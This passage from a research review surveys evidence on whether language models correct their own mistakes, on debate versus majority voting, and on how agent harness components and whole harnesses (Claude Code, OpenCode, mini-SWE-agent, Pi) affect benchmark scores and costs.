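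In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of research up to May 2024, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that both problems were common. They found no convincing case of a model improving its best first answer on general tasks using only feedback it had been prompted to write. The exceptions were tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check the names one at a time. Models could usually use reliable feedback well, so they concluded that the bottleneck was producing it.

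### What a failing test adds

Suppose a model has to translate a C++ function into Python. The function adds two whole numbers and divides by 2, dropping any fraction. The model writes `(a + b) // 2`, which looks right because `//` is Python's whole-number division. Asked to check its work, the model compares the two versions, finds the same formula in both, and approves the translation. Then a test runs the function on −3 and −4. The correct result is −3, but the translation returns −4, because C++ rounds −3.5 towards zero and Python's `//` rounds it down. Unlike the request to check, the test result gives the model evidence that the problem involves negative numbers and rounding, so the model can now replace the operator.

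*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on translating 560 C++ functions into Python and then repairing their translations. Over 30 percent of the successful repairs fixed mistakes caused by differences between the two languages. GPT-4 translated 77.3 percent of the functions correctly at first. This rose to 78.2 percent, about five more functions, when it judged and revised its code without running it. With the results of failed tests, it reached 88.8 percent.

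The same tests determined the final score, so these repairs also had a reliable signal for when to stop. This setup is fair if the user really has the tests. A stricter experiment on MBPP showed the model one test and hid two. Self-review without running the code raised GPT-4's score from 72.8 to 76.0 percent, and revising with the test result raised it to 80.6 percent.

Retrieved documents can play the same role for factual questions. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model searches the web for evidence about its answer before revising it. ChatGPT scored 32.7 percent on HotpotQA with a chain of thought, 33.1 after a critique from memory and 40.3 after a critique with search results. An agent that searched before answering scored 39.1, so most of the gain on this benchmark probably came from the documents rather than from revising. On AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous questions, searching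 to check an answer scored 62.0 percent, compared with 52.0 for searching first.

Outside feedback mattered less when ChatGPT wrote small programs to solve GSM8K problems. Critiquing the programs without running them raised its score from 72.5 to 77.0 percent, and including the results of running them raised it to 78.2 percent. This conflicts with the results of Huang and colleagues, though the worked examples in the critique prompt may have helped.

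Even when a model sees real test results, repairing a failed program may work less well than writing a new one. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairs with fresh attempts on APPS, a set of coding problems from interviews and competitions, keeping the total number of programs equal. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and one repair of each, its pass rate was 5 percent higher, in relative terms, than with 20 fresh programs. With two programs and ten repairs of each, it was 3 percent lower than with 22 fresh ones. A varied set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is close to correct.

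An error message shows that a program is wrong, but the model still has to work out why, and the quality of its explanations also limited the results. When people, rather than GPT-4, explained the bugs, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3 to 52.6 percent.

### Debate between copies of a model

Debate replaces the single critic with several copies of the model. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), each copy answers alone, then reads the other copies' answers and reasoning and updates its own. One problem asks for the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the second solution, the first copy corrected the number of rubies but still miscounted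 the emeralds, and answered 560. It reached 595 after another round.

Two rounds of debate among three copies of ChatGPT scored 85 percent on GSM8K, compared with 77 percent for one copy and 81 percent for a majority vote. In some cases every copy started with a wrong answer and the debate still ended with the right one, which a vote can't do. But the test used only 100 problems, and the debate used three times as many answers as the vote (nine versus three).

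Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and gave both methods the same number of answers.

| Answers generated | Debate (%) | Majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5 |
| 6 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| 9 | 83.0 | 88.2 |

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared nine debate set-ups with a vote over the five copies' first answers, which takes less compute. Across seven benchmarks, the vote averaged 76.9 percent with a small Qwen model, and the best debate averaged 73.8. With a small Llama model, the averages were 72.4 and 69.9. The gap for Qwen came entirely from a set of arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99 percent and no debate exceeded 84. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen's best debate scored about the same as the vote.

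Their explanation treats a copy's belief as a tally. Suppose each copy starts with six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one, answers in those proportions, and adds a point for every answer it reads. Five answers will on average include three right and two wrong, so the tally becomes nine to six, which is still 60 percent. If $p_t$ is the belief in the right answer after round $t$, then

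$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid p_t] = p_t.$$

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A particular debate may make the answers better or worse, but on average it doesn't improve them. This result depends on the assumption that copies count answers without weighing the arguments for them. It would not apply to a model that can recognise a better argument, and Choi and colleagues did improve debate by giving correct answers more influence.

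In more recent experiments, voting has mostly been a better use of tokens than debate. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debates among small models beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The advantage disappeared against a vote over nine samples, and debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents reread each other's answers. The debates did correct mistakes, with teams of different agents overturning 63.7 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of identical agents.

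*MADIAVE* (2025) reports a counterexample, in which two copies of GPT-4o debating for five rounds scored 87.9 percent on inferring product attributes, against 86.7 percent for a vote over ten answers. Other ways of dividing the ten calls did no better than the vote, so the advantage depended on the set-up. *HCP-MAD* (2026), which combines debate between different models with weighted voting, scored 54.0 percent on GPQA and 52.5 percent with a simple vote, but that would be a difference of three questions if the test was the 198-question Diamond set.

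### Whether reasoning models correct themselves

The early negative results came from models that had not been trained specifically to find their own mistakes. Kamoi and colleagues later added a note on o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to recognise and fix its errors as it reasons. This example fits their finding that large-scale training can produce self-correction where prompts had failed.

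*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether models recover from errors inserted into their reasoning. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, openly backtracked and recovered in 81.9 percent of cases on MATH-500 problems, but in only 42.7 percent on GSM8K. In another 20.1 percent of the GSM8K cases, it gave the right final answer without correcting the error in its reasoning, and in the remaining 37.2 percent it did not recover. Models of the DeepSeek-R1 family openly corrected fewer than 6 percent of the GSM8K errors, but reached the right answer without a visible correction in 55 to 78 percent of cases. Counting only visible corrections can therefore greatly underestimate how often a model recovers.

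The kind of error also affects self-correction. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that 78 percent of Qwen3-14B's successful corrections followed an explicit error, such as a contradiction or a failed check. In the rest, the model went back to an earlier step without one. If a model misreads a question but reasons consistently from there, it may never reach the kind of explicit error that preceded most of these corrections.

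A model's confidence is also an unreliable warning of error. Althoubi compared the same weights with reasoning on and off, and found that a higher probability on the model's answer could predict that it was right with reasoning off, but wrong with reasoning on. More structure in the reasoning may help models locate their errors, as *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) argues from work with eight open models of up to 120 billion weights.

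These studies used open models, many of them small, so the best commercial models may well correct themselves more reliably. But a more accurate model has more right answers that a review could spoil. At 98 percent accuracy, an extra review helps only if it is more than 49 times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one.

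## Experiments that add or remove parts of an agent

An agent can use outside feedback after every action, not just after a finished attempt. How well it uses that feedback depends on its harness, which may have a dozen parts. Researchers use ablations to find out which parts help.

### Reasoning, acting and observing

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced the loop that most agents still use. The model writes a thought and an action, the harness carries out the action, and the result (the observation) goes into the context for the next round. If $A$ is the set of actions the environment accepts and $L$ is the set of all possible texts, the model chooses from

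$$\hat{A} = A \cup L.$$

A thought is an element of $L$. It changes nothing outside the context and produces no observation, but the model can use it in later steps.

For HotpotQA questions, the model had three actions: search for a Wikipedia article and get its first five sentences, look up a word on that page, or finish with an answer. The prompt contained six worked examples, one of which asks whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first.

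| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find both magazines and compare their dates | search[Arthur's Magazine] | A US literary periodical, 1844–1846 |
| It started in 1844; the other one is next | search[First for Women] | A women's magazine, started in 1989 |
| 1844 is earlier than 1989 | finish[Arthur's Magazine] | – |

With this prompt, PaLM answered 27.4 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly. It scored 25.7 percent when the examples contained actions but no thoughts, and 29.4 percent with a chain of thought and no searching. Yao and colleagues read 200 of the runs and found that invented facts caused 56 percent of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, often by repeating the same step, and 23 percent of its failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. The best method scored 35.1 percent by combining the two. It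 used ReAct first, then took a vote over 21 chains of thought if the agent found no answer within seven steps.

Thoughts made a larger difference in the simulated household of ALFWorld, where the best ReAct prompt completed 71 percent of tasks and the best prompt without thoughts completed 45 percent. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that success depended on how closely the examples resembled the task, not on mixing reasoning with actions. Similarity alone can't explain the 26-point gap, because both prompts used the same example tasks, but it may explain why both worked as well as they did.

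### Common parts and fixed workflows

Designers have added many parts to this loop.

| Part | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Code execution | Runs commands or programs that the model writes, and returns the output |
| Retrieval | Searches documents or code and adds the best matches to the context |
| Editing tools | Offers commands for opening files and replacing particular lines |
| Task list | Stores a to-do list that the model updates, and shows it again later |
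| Context compression | Shortens or summarises older text when the context gets long |
| Stored skills | Lists written procedures, such as how to diagnose a failed build, and loads one when the model asks for it |
| Subagents | Runs a separate loop with its own context and returns a report |

A task list or a summary adds no outside information, unlike code execution and retrieval, so any benefit must come from the model making better use of what it already has.

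Willison, in *Building effective agents*, lists five patterns for workflows from a guide by the AI company Anthropic:

- Chaining passes the output of one call to the next, for example to write a document and then translate it.
- Routing uses a first call to decide which model or prompt should handle a request, so that easy requests can go to a cheaper model.
- Parallel calls work on separate pieces, such as the pages of a scanned document, or vote on the same question.
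- An orchestrator hands out subtasks, such as searches of different sources, and combines the results.
- An evaluator loop has one model check another's work.

According to Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents*, chains, parallel calls and evaluator loops cover the vast majority of production uses. The company bases this judgement on its work with dozens of teams rather than on a controlled comparison.

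*Agentless* (2024) used a fixed workflow with the same steps as the locate-repair-test workflow for the online shop. It fixed 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (32 percent), more than any open-source agent at the time, at a cost of \$0.70 per issue. This is evidence that the agents of 2024 gained little from choosing their own steps, though the comparison is between whole systems that often ran on different models. OpenAI later used *Agentless* to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

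### Editing tools in 2024 and 2026

The command line gives an agent access to everything in a repository, but early models used it badly. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) added commands designed for a model. Its file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time, and an edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. A linter, which finds mistakes in code without running it, checks each edit. If it finds a serious error, the harness discards the edit and shows the model the error. The harness also shortens every observation except the last five to one line.

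GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0 percent of SWE-bench Lite with this interface and 11.0 percent with the command line alone. The researchers then changed one part at a time.

| Change to the interface | Issues solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
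| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0 |
| All earlier observations kept in full | 15.0 |
| No demonstration in the prompt | 16.3 |

One percentage point is three issues, so chance could explain the smaller differences, but the edit command clearly mattered. A search tool copied from editors made for people gave worse results than having no search tool, because the model stepped through every match until it ran out of budget or context. Failed edits also tended to lead to more failures. An attempt to edit eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent once the first try had failed.

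Newer models no longer seem to need such help. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced all the tools of two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with a single tool that runs code. They ran 100 SWE-bench tasks and 93 self-contained computing tasks three times each. Pass rates differed by less than three points from those of the cheapest set-up with more tools, and none of the differences was significant.

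Costs changed more. The single tool made Claude Code 25 percent cheaper on the computing tasks and Codex 20 percent cheaper on SWE-bench. Codex put several look-ups into one script and printed only the output it needed. On SWE-bench, Claude Code became 14 percent more expensive, partly because it had to write a script for every edit, though this difference could be due to chance. Editing tools now mainly affect how much it costs to fix a bug, whereas they used to determine whether an agent could fix it at all.

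### Adding parts one at a time

The most detailed recent experiment on coding agents is *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line, and built NanoHarness, a version whose parts they could switch on separately. They tested it on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent can run an existing program and must write a new repository of code that behaves the same way. A task can take tens of thousands of lines of code. They used two open-weight models with reasoning switched off and allowed up to 300 steps per task.

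Without additions, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.88 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.14. The table gives the change in score from each part, in percentage points, and the change in the number of tokens the model read.

| Part added | Qwen, score | DeepSeek, score | Qwen, tokens read | DeepSeek, tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% | +19% |
| Task list | small gain | small gain | +21% | +4% |
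| Stored skills | gain | larger gain | +13% | +3% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% | −77% |
| General subagents | loss | loss | +10% | +52% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% | −10% |
| All of these | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% | +7% |

The file tools let the model read, write and edit files and find them by name. They helped here even though removing editing tools had hardly affected bug fixing, perhaps because writing a whole repository involves far more work on files.

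The general subagents handle the stages of a software project, from requirements and architecture to code, tests and repairs. The task-specific ones study how the original program behaves, compare it with the new one on the same inputs, and review the result before submission. These jobs closely match what ProgramBench scores, so the gain from the task-specific subagents reflects the researchers' knowledge of the task as well as any benefit of delegation. Delegating to the general subagents made the results worse.

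Hu and colleagues looked at how often the agent ran the original program to learn its behaviour. When copying the data-processing tool jq, the plain agent ran the original 133 times without covering the main functions, and its program passed 25 percent of the tests. With NanoHarness, the agent ran it 43 times and passed 68 percent. On a calendar program, the plain agent stopped after three runs and passed 62 percent, while the agent with NanoHarness made 45 runs and passed 75 percent. The better result came with fewer runs on jq and more on the calendar program, so a rule demanding more testing would not have had the same effect.

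Context compression saved the most tokens and did the most measured harm. The harness moved long outputs into files, shortened old messages and, if the context was still too long, had the model summarise it. Hu and colleagues think this removed requirements and details that the agent needed later. The agents also took far fewer steps, with the average falling from 104 to 62 for Qwen and from 142 to 54 for DeepSeek, so part of the loss may have come from stopping early. SWE-agent had gained three points from shortening old observations, but it worked on small bug fixes with a weaker model.

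Some of the gains came with extra computation. With the full harness, Qwen made 131 percent more tool calls and DeepSeek made 84 percent more, and both models wrote more. Reading more text can't fully explain the gains, because DeepSeek gained 4.46 points from task-specific subagents while reading 10 percent fewer tokens. But it also wrote 30 percent more, and the experiment didn't include a plain agent with a matching budget.

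### Parts that interfere with one another

In NanoHarness, file tools and task-specific subagents would together add 10.5 points to Qwen's score if their effects were independent, but all the parts together added only 7.4. The two may overlap, or compression and general subagents may still have lowered the score inside the full harness. Hu and colleagues tested each part alone and all of them together, so they can't distinguish these explanations without also testing the full harness with one part removed.

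A part's value depends on which other parts the agent has, so adding it and removing it can give very different results, both of them correct. Suppose an agent solves 40 percent of its tasks alone, 50 percent with a test runner, 50 percent with a code reviewer, and 52 percent with both, because the two parts mostly catch the same mistakes. Adding either part to the plain agent raises its score by ten percentage points, but removing either from the full agent lowers it by only two.

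With few enough parts, a researcher can test every combination. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this with tools, planning, memory, step-by-step reasoning and reflection, which make 32 combinations. Liu then calculated each part's Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the five parts. If $f(S)$ is the score with the set of parts $S$, the value of part $i$ is

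$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(4-|S|)!}{5!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

The table gives these values for Llama-3.1-8B, in points out of 100.

| Part | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +17.7 | +19.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| Reflection | +0.4 | +6.5 |
| Memory | −1.6 | +1.5 |
| Planning | −2.9 | −5.7 |

The best set of parts depended on both the task and the model. On HotpotQA, an agent with only tools scored 23.3 over ten repetitions, and one with all five parts scored 17.7. On GSM8K, the best set was tools, reasoning and reflection, at 43 percent, while all five parts reached 24 percent, about the same as tools alone. Adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's HotpotQA score but raised that of the 70-billion-weight version by seven points in a single run. With Claude Haiku 4.5, adding other parts to tools made no real difference.

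These results justify testing subsets of an agent's parts, but they don't reliably show which parts a strong agent needs. Each run had at most four short steps, so planning had little chance to help. The GSM8K scores are also suspiciously low. In the experiment by Pushkin and colleagues, the same Llama model scored 81.4 percent with "Let's think step by step" and no agent, so even Liu's best combination seems to have made the model perform worse.

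### An instruction to stop and report

Very small changes to a harness can matter too. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared two versions of a Codex-based agent that differed in a single instruction. The baseline instruction was "Continue working until you have completed your task." The other told the model to continue only while it was confident, and otherwise to "stop and report it back to me before taking further action".

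Nobody read the reports. Whenever the model stopped, a short script sent it a message that restated the goal, suggested rereading the task description if necessary, and instructed it to continue. The baseline agent got the same message if it stopped early, but its instruction gave it less reason to stop.

Rodionov also tested two agents with parts made for ARC-AGI-3. In one, a script restarted the game after each loss, and the model had instructions not to restart it. The game's description already covered when to restart, so the script added no information. The other, a specialised agent, also sorted its records by level and attempt and had to keep a written account of how the game worked. The scores combine the levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to people.

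| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop and report | With scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57 | 34.86 | 45.92 | 53.19 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45 | 52.36 | 61.44 | 71.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.81 | 77.33 | 84.59 | 92.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.59 | 90.96 | 93.31 | 97.85 |

The instruction added between 1.37 and 7.29 points. A script that pressed the restart button helped at every setting, closing 34 to 60 percent of the remaining gap to the specialised agent. This is a little surprising, since the model could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

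Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3, so the gains there could partly reflect a good fit to those 25 games. A set of labyrinth puzzles is a fairer test because he didn't use it to choose the instruction. On those puzzles, the instruction raised scores in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.23 points, and lowered the score by 0.20 points in the eighth. On Terminal-Bench, the effect ranged from −1.50 to +2.25 points, with no clear direction.

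The better agents also had higher token costs. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the instruction raised the token cost by 52 percent, and scripted restarts then roughly tripled it, so extra computation could explain much of the gain. It is a weaker explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort, which gained 6.5 points while its token cost rose by 2 percent. Better play can also raise the token cost, because an agent that reaches a new level has more of the game left to play. Rodionov's experiment doesn't separate the effect of using information better from the effect of extra computation.

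More experience did not reliably help either. When the agents first solved seven practice labyrinths, GPT-5.5 scored between 2.4 and 8.5 points lower on the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about two points at extra high effort and had mixed results at maximum effort.

### Taking structure away

Some parts of an agent exist because older models couldn't do a job themselves. In machine-learning engineering, where an agent trains models to compete on real datasets, many harnesses prompt the model for a complete program, run it, and choose which version to improve next. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested whether this kind of harness still helps. Each comparison held the model, hardware and time fixed and used tasks from MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions.

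Letting the model read files and run code itself gave by far the largest improvement. The researchers then tried four search strategies for choosing which earlier solution the next session should build on, including always taking the best one and always starting from scratch. No strategy significantly beat another. Giving the model one 24-hour session with a few simple tools and no search won medals significantly more often than any of the four strategies.

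Adding structure back to the single session did not help. On 14 tasks, the single session earned a medal in 55.7 percent of runs, compared with 45.2 percent when the harness encouraged it to use subagents. Three parallel sessions earned medals in 52.4 percent of runs, but only 33.3 percent when they could also send each other messages. The comparison controlled for time but not tokens, and parallel sessions had to share one machine, so the results do not show that multi-agent designs are worse in general. Running three sessions produced better solutions, but the agents were worse at choosing which one to submit. The smallest model in the study, Gemma 4 31B, may have benefited from a more elaborate harness.

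Memory systems are also candidates for removal. Usually the harness summarises old text or stores it behind a special search tool. In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead kept the entire history as a variable in the agent's programming environment. The full history isn't in the model's context, but the model can search it with ordinary code. When the context fills up, the model starts a subagent to continue the job and passes it the variable, so nothing is lost in copying.

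Li and colleagues tested this on StuLife, which simulates a student's year in 1,284 consecutive tasks. Of these, 207 require information from more than 50 tasks earlier. With GPT-5.4 nano, the agent passed 72.5 percent of those 207. Letta, a harness with a dedicated memory system, passed 66.6 percent in its better configuration and cost six times as much for the whole year (\$93.80 against \$15.60). When Li and colleagues removed the variables containing the prompt and history from their agent but still allowed subagents, its pass rate fell to 38.5 percent.

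One exam question depended on a lecture from 291 tasks earlier. In a typical run, the agent had by then handed its work to a new subagent 65 times. It searched the history for the names in the question, found the right lectures in one step and answered correctly, as it did in five of six runs. Letta's search tool also returned the question and lectures with similar names, and Letta answered correctly in four of twelve runs. Without the variables, each agent had to write out its instructions again for the next one. After several copies, the instruction to keep a history had disappeared, and the agent answered correctly in none of the twelve runs.

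## Comparisons of one model in different harnesses

Ablations change one part of a harness at a time, but most users choose between finished products, each with its own prompts, tools, limits and rules for trimming the conversation. A whole-harness comparison runs the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses. It can't show which part of a harness caused a difference, but it measures how much the choice of product affects the results.

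Leaderboards are a poor way to compare harnesses, because entrants often choose both the model and the harness. On the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked SWE-bench tasks, Hu and colleagues found gaps of up to 19.4 points between harnesses running the same model. Claude models in the same harness differed by up to 22.8 points. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues introduced in 2025, is more systematic. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the project as running models and harnesses across nine benchmarks, reporting cost as well as accuracy, and analysing the logs for shortcuts and failed tool calls.

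Controlled comparisons mostly use the same few harnesses. These include Claude Code, Codex, the minimal mini-SWE-agent, Pi (which has just four tools) and three open-source products with many features (OpenCode, OpenHands and Goose). *Harness Engineering* (2026) puts mini-SWE-agent at roughly 100 lines of code, yet its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the scores come from different models and dates.

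### Reruns as a yardstick

Rerunning an unchanged set-up can change its score by several points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which scores from ten runs of the same model and harness on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Most comparisons use only one run per combination of model and harness, so they can't distinguish a harness effect of that size from chance.

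Liu and Han, at Shandong University, therefore reran their own set-ups and compared a change of harness with no change at all. Suppose that out of $n$ tasks, $b$ pass only in the first run and $c$ pass only in the second. Then

$$\text{difference in score} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}.$$

If seven tasks out of 100 pass only in the first run and six only in the second, the scores differ by one point, but 13 outcomes have changed.

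The study ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, rerunning an agent flipped a median of 13 percent of outcomes, and so did changing the harness. Changing the model flipped 26 percent. The agents also edited nearly the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun.

If a harness is better at particular tasks, it should win the same ones again in a second run. Liu and Han checked this with two Qwen models. Two harnesses got different results in both runs on 12 tasks. The same harness won both times on five of them, which is about what chance would produce. When Liu and Han compared the two models in the same way, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

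This doesn't prove that the harnesses are equally good. With 45 tasks, the test detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a difference of five points 80% of the time. Even with 445 tasks, a single run can mislead. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, only 0.2 points separated the best harness from the worst. When they repeated the run, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode. That gap was statistically significant on its own, but not once they combined the two runs.

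### Small differences in score

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the larger set, with a second figure where Liu and Han repeated the run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (on 391 tasks) | 93.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5, 70.3 | 66.6 | 69.7 |

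Claude Code sends the most text with each request and mini-SWE-agent the least, but their averages differ by only 0.2 points. For each model separately, the data rule out a difference of more than five points between these two.

OpenCode was eight to nine points worse with Qwen3.8-27B. Judging from the logs, this may be because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a long response hit the output limit, and OpenCode did not. The limit ended 34 OpenCode runs, and 33 of them failed. On the tasks where this had happened with either Qwen model or a related setting, raising the limit increased the number of successful runs from 86 to 99 out of 146, although that gain could be due to chance.

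With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, reported on an earlier version of the study with five models, in which the only clear effect on scores was OpenCode's loss. OpenCode's advantage appeared only after two more models were added.

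Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences. They ran two models on 50 command-line tasks, once in each of three harnesses. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose solved 48 percent and both OpenCode and OpenHands solved 50. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose solved 38 percent and the other two 46. The largest gap was only four tasks. The failures differed more than the scores. Vats and Golev classed 14 of OpenHands's failures as plausible but wrong solutions, and none of Goose's or OpenCode's. OpenCode more often ran out of time. A user would need to check OpenHands's finished work more carefully, even though it scored at least as well as the others.

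Dickson describes a third study with similar results, HarnessTax, by researchers at UC Berkeley and Arena. They ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi, on 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, three times per task. The choice of harness changed scores by a few points but multiplied costs.

### Differences in cost

In Liu and Han's experiment, the effect of the harness on cost depended heavily on the model. The table gives the average cost per task, in yuan except where marked. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash row covers the larger set of tasks, and all other rows cover the 45 hardest.

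| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview | 2.86 | 4.13 | 2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$0.42 | \$0.39 | \$0.39 | 1.08 |

In a second run with GLM-5.3-Flash, the ratio was 4.0. Over both runs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be due to chance. But each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

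A harness resends its instructions, its tool descriptions and the conversation so far with every request. If the fixed part has $P$ tokens and each step adds $h$ tokens to the conversation, then without any trimming, $n$ steps use about

$$nP + h\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. The fixed part has 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But the second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a light harness can still use more tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps on average in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each step added 500 tokens in both, that would come to about 4.4 million tokens in Claude Code and 5.0 million in mini-SWE-agent.

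Vats and Golev report a much larger difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. This figure is probably too high. With Qwen, Goose's reported 28,142 tokens per solved task works out to about 13,500 per attempt, or 750 per turn. Mini-SWE-agent sends more than 750 tokens of fixed text with every request, and Goose is a much larger harness, so Goose's total may leave out most of the text it resends. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as a possible cause. Between OpenCode and OpenHands, for which they used the same kind of count, the gap was only 1.4-fold with Qwen and 1.8-fold with MiniMax.

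Token counts are easy to misinterpret. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared vendors' own harnesses with a neutral one. A later review found that the study had misinterpreted its token counts, so the researchers had to recalculate every cost from the raw records.

### Large differences in score

Other studies find that the harness can matter as much as the model. Li and colleagues tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. They assembled a coding agent from a framework called openJiuwen. These were the percentages of tasks solved on one benchmark, a set of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

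| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Vendor's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 55.6 (Codex) |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 | – |

Claude leads GPT-6 Astra by 7.94 points in OpenHands but trails it by 30.16 points in Pi. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so chance could explain Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands. Chance is unlikely to explain why Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in Pi than in OpenHands. If reruns flip 13 percent of outcomes here too, about eight tasks would flip, and even if all eight had gone against Claude, they would account for less than half of the drop.

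The more expensive combination was often no better. GPT-6 Astra cost \$4.66 per task in Pi and \$19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks.

### What the traces show

Li and colleagues read the records of matched runs to find out why the results differed. The models started almost all repairs themselves, so the results depended heavily on whether the models learned that something had gone wrong.

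One task required moving the text in an image. In Pi, Kimi K3 wrote a script for the image editor GIMP but left out the command to quit, so GIMP waited for more input. Neither Pi nor the model had set a time limit on the shell command, so it never returned, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline without an output file. In openJiuwen, the model made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing command, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed the task.

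Across two benchmarks, 34 of about 900 Pi runs with five models got stuck on a final command in this way, so the missing limit probably doesn't explain most of Claude's low score. GPT-6 Astra was less exposed because it set its own time limit on 56 to 67 percent of its shell commands in Pi.

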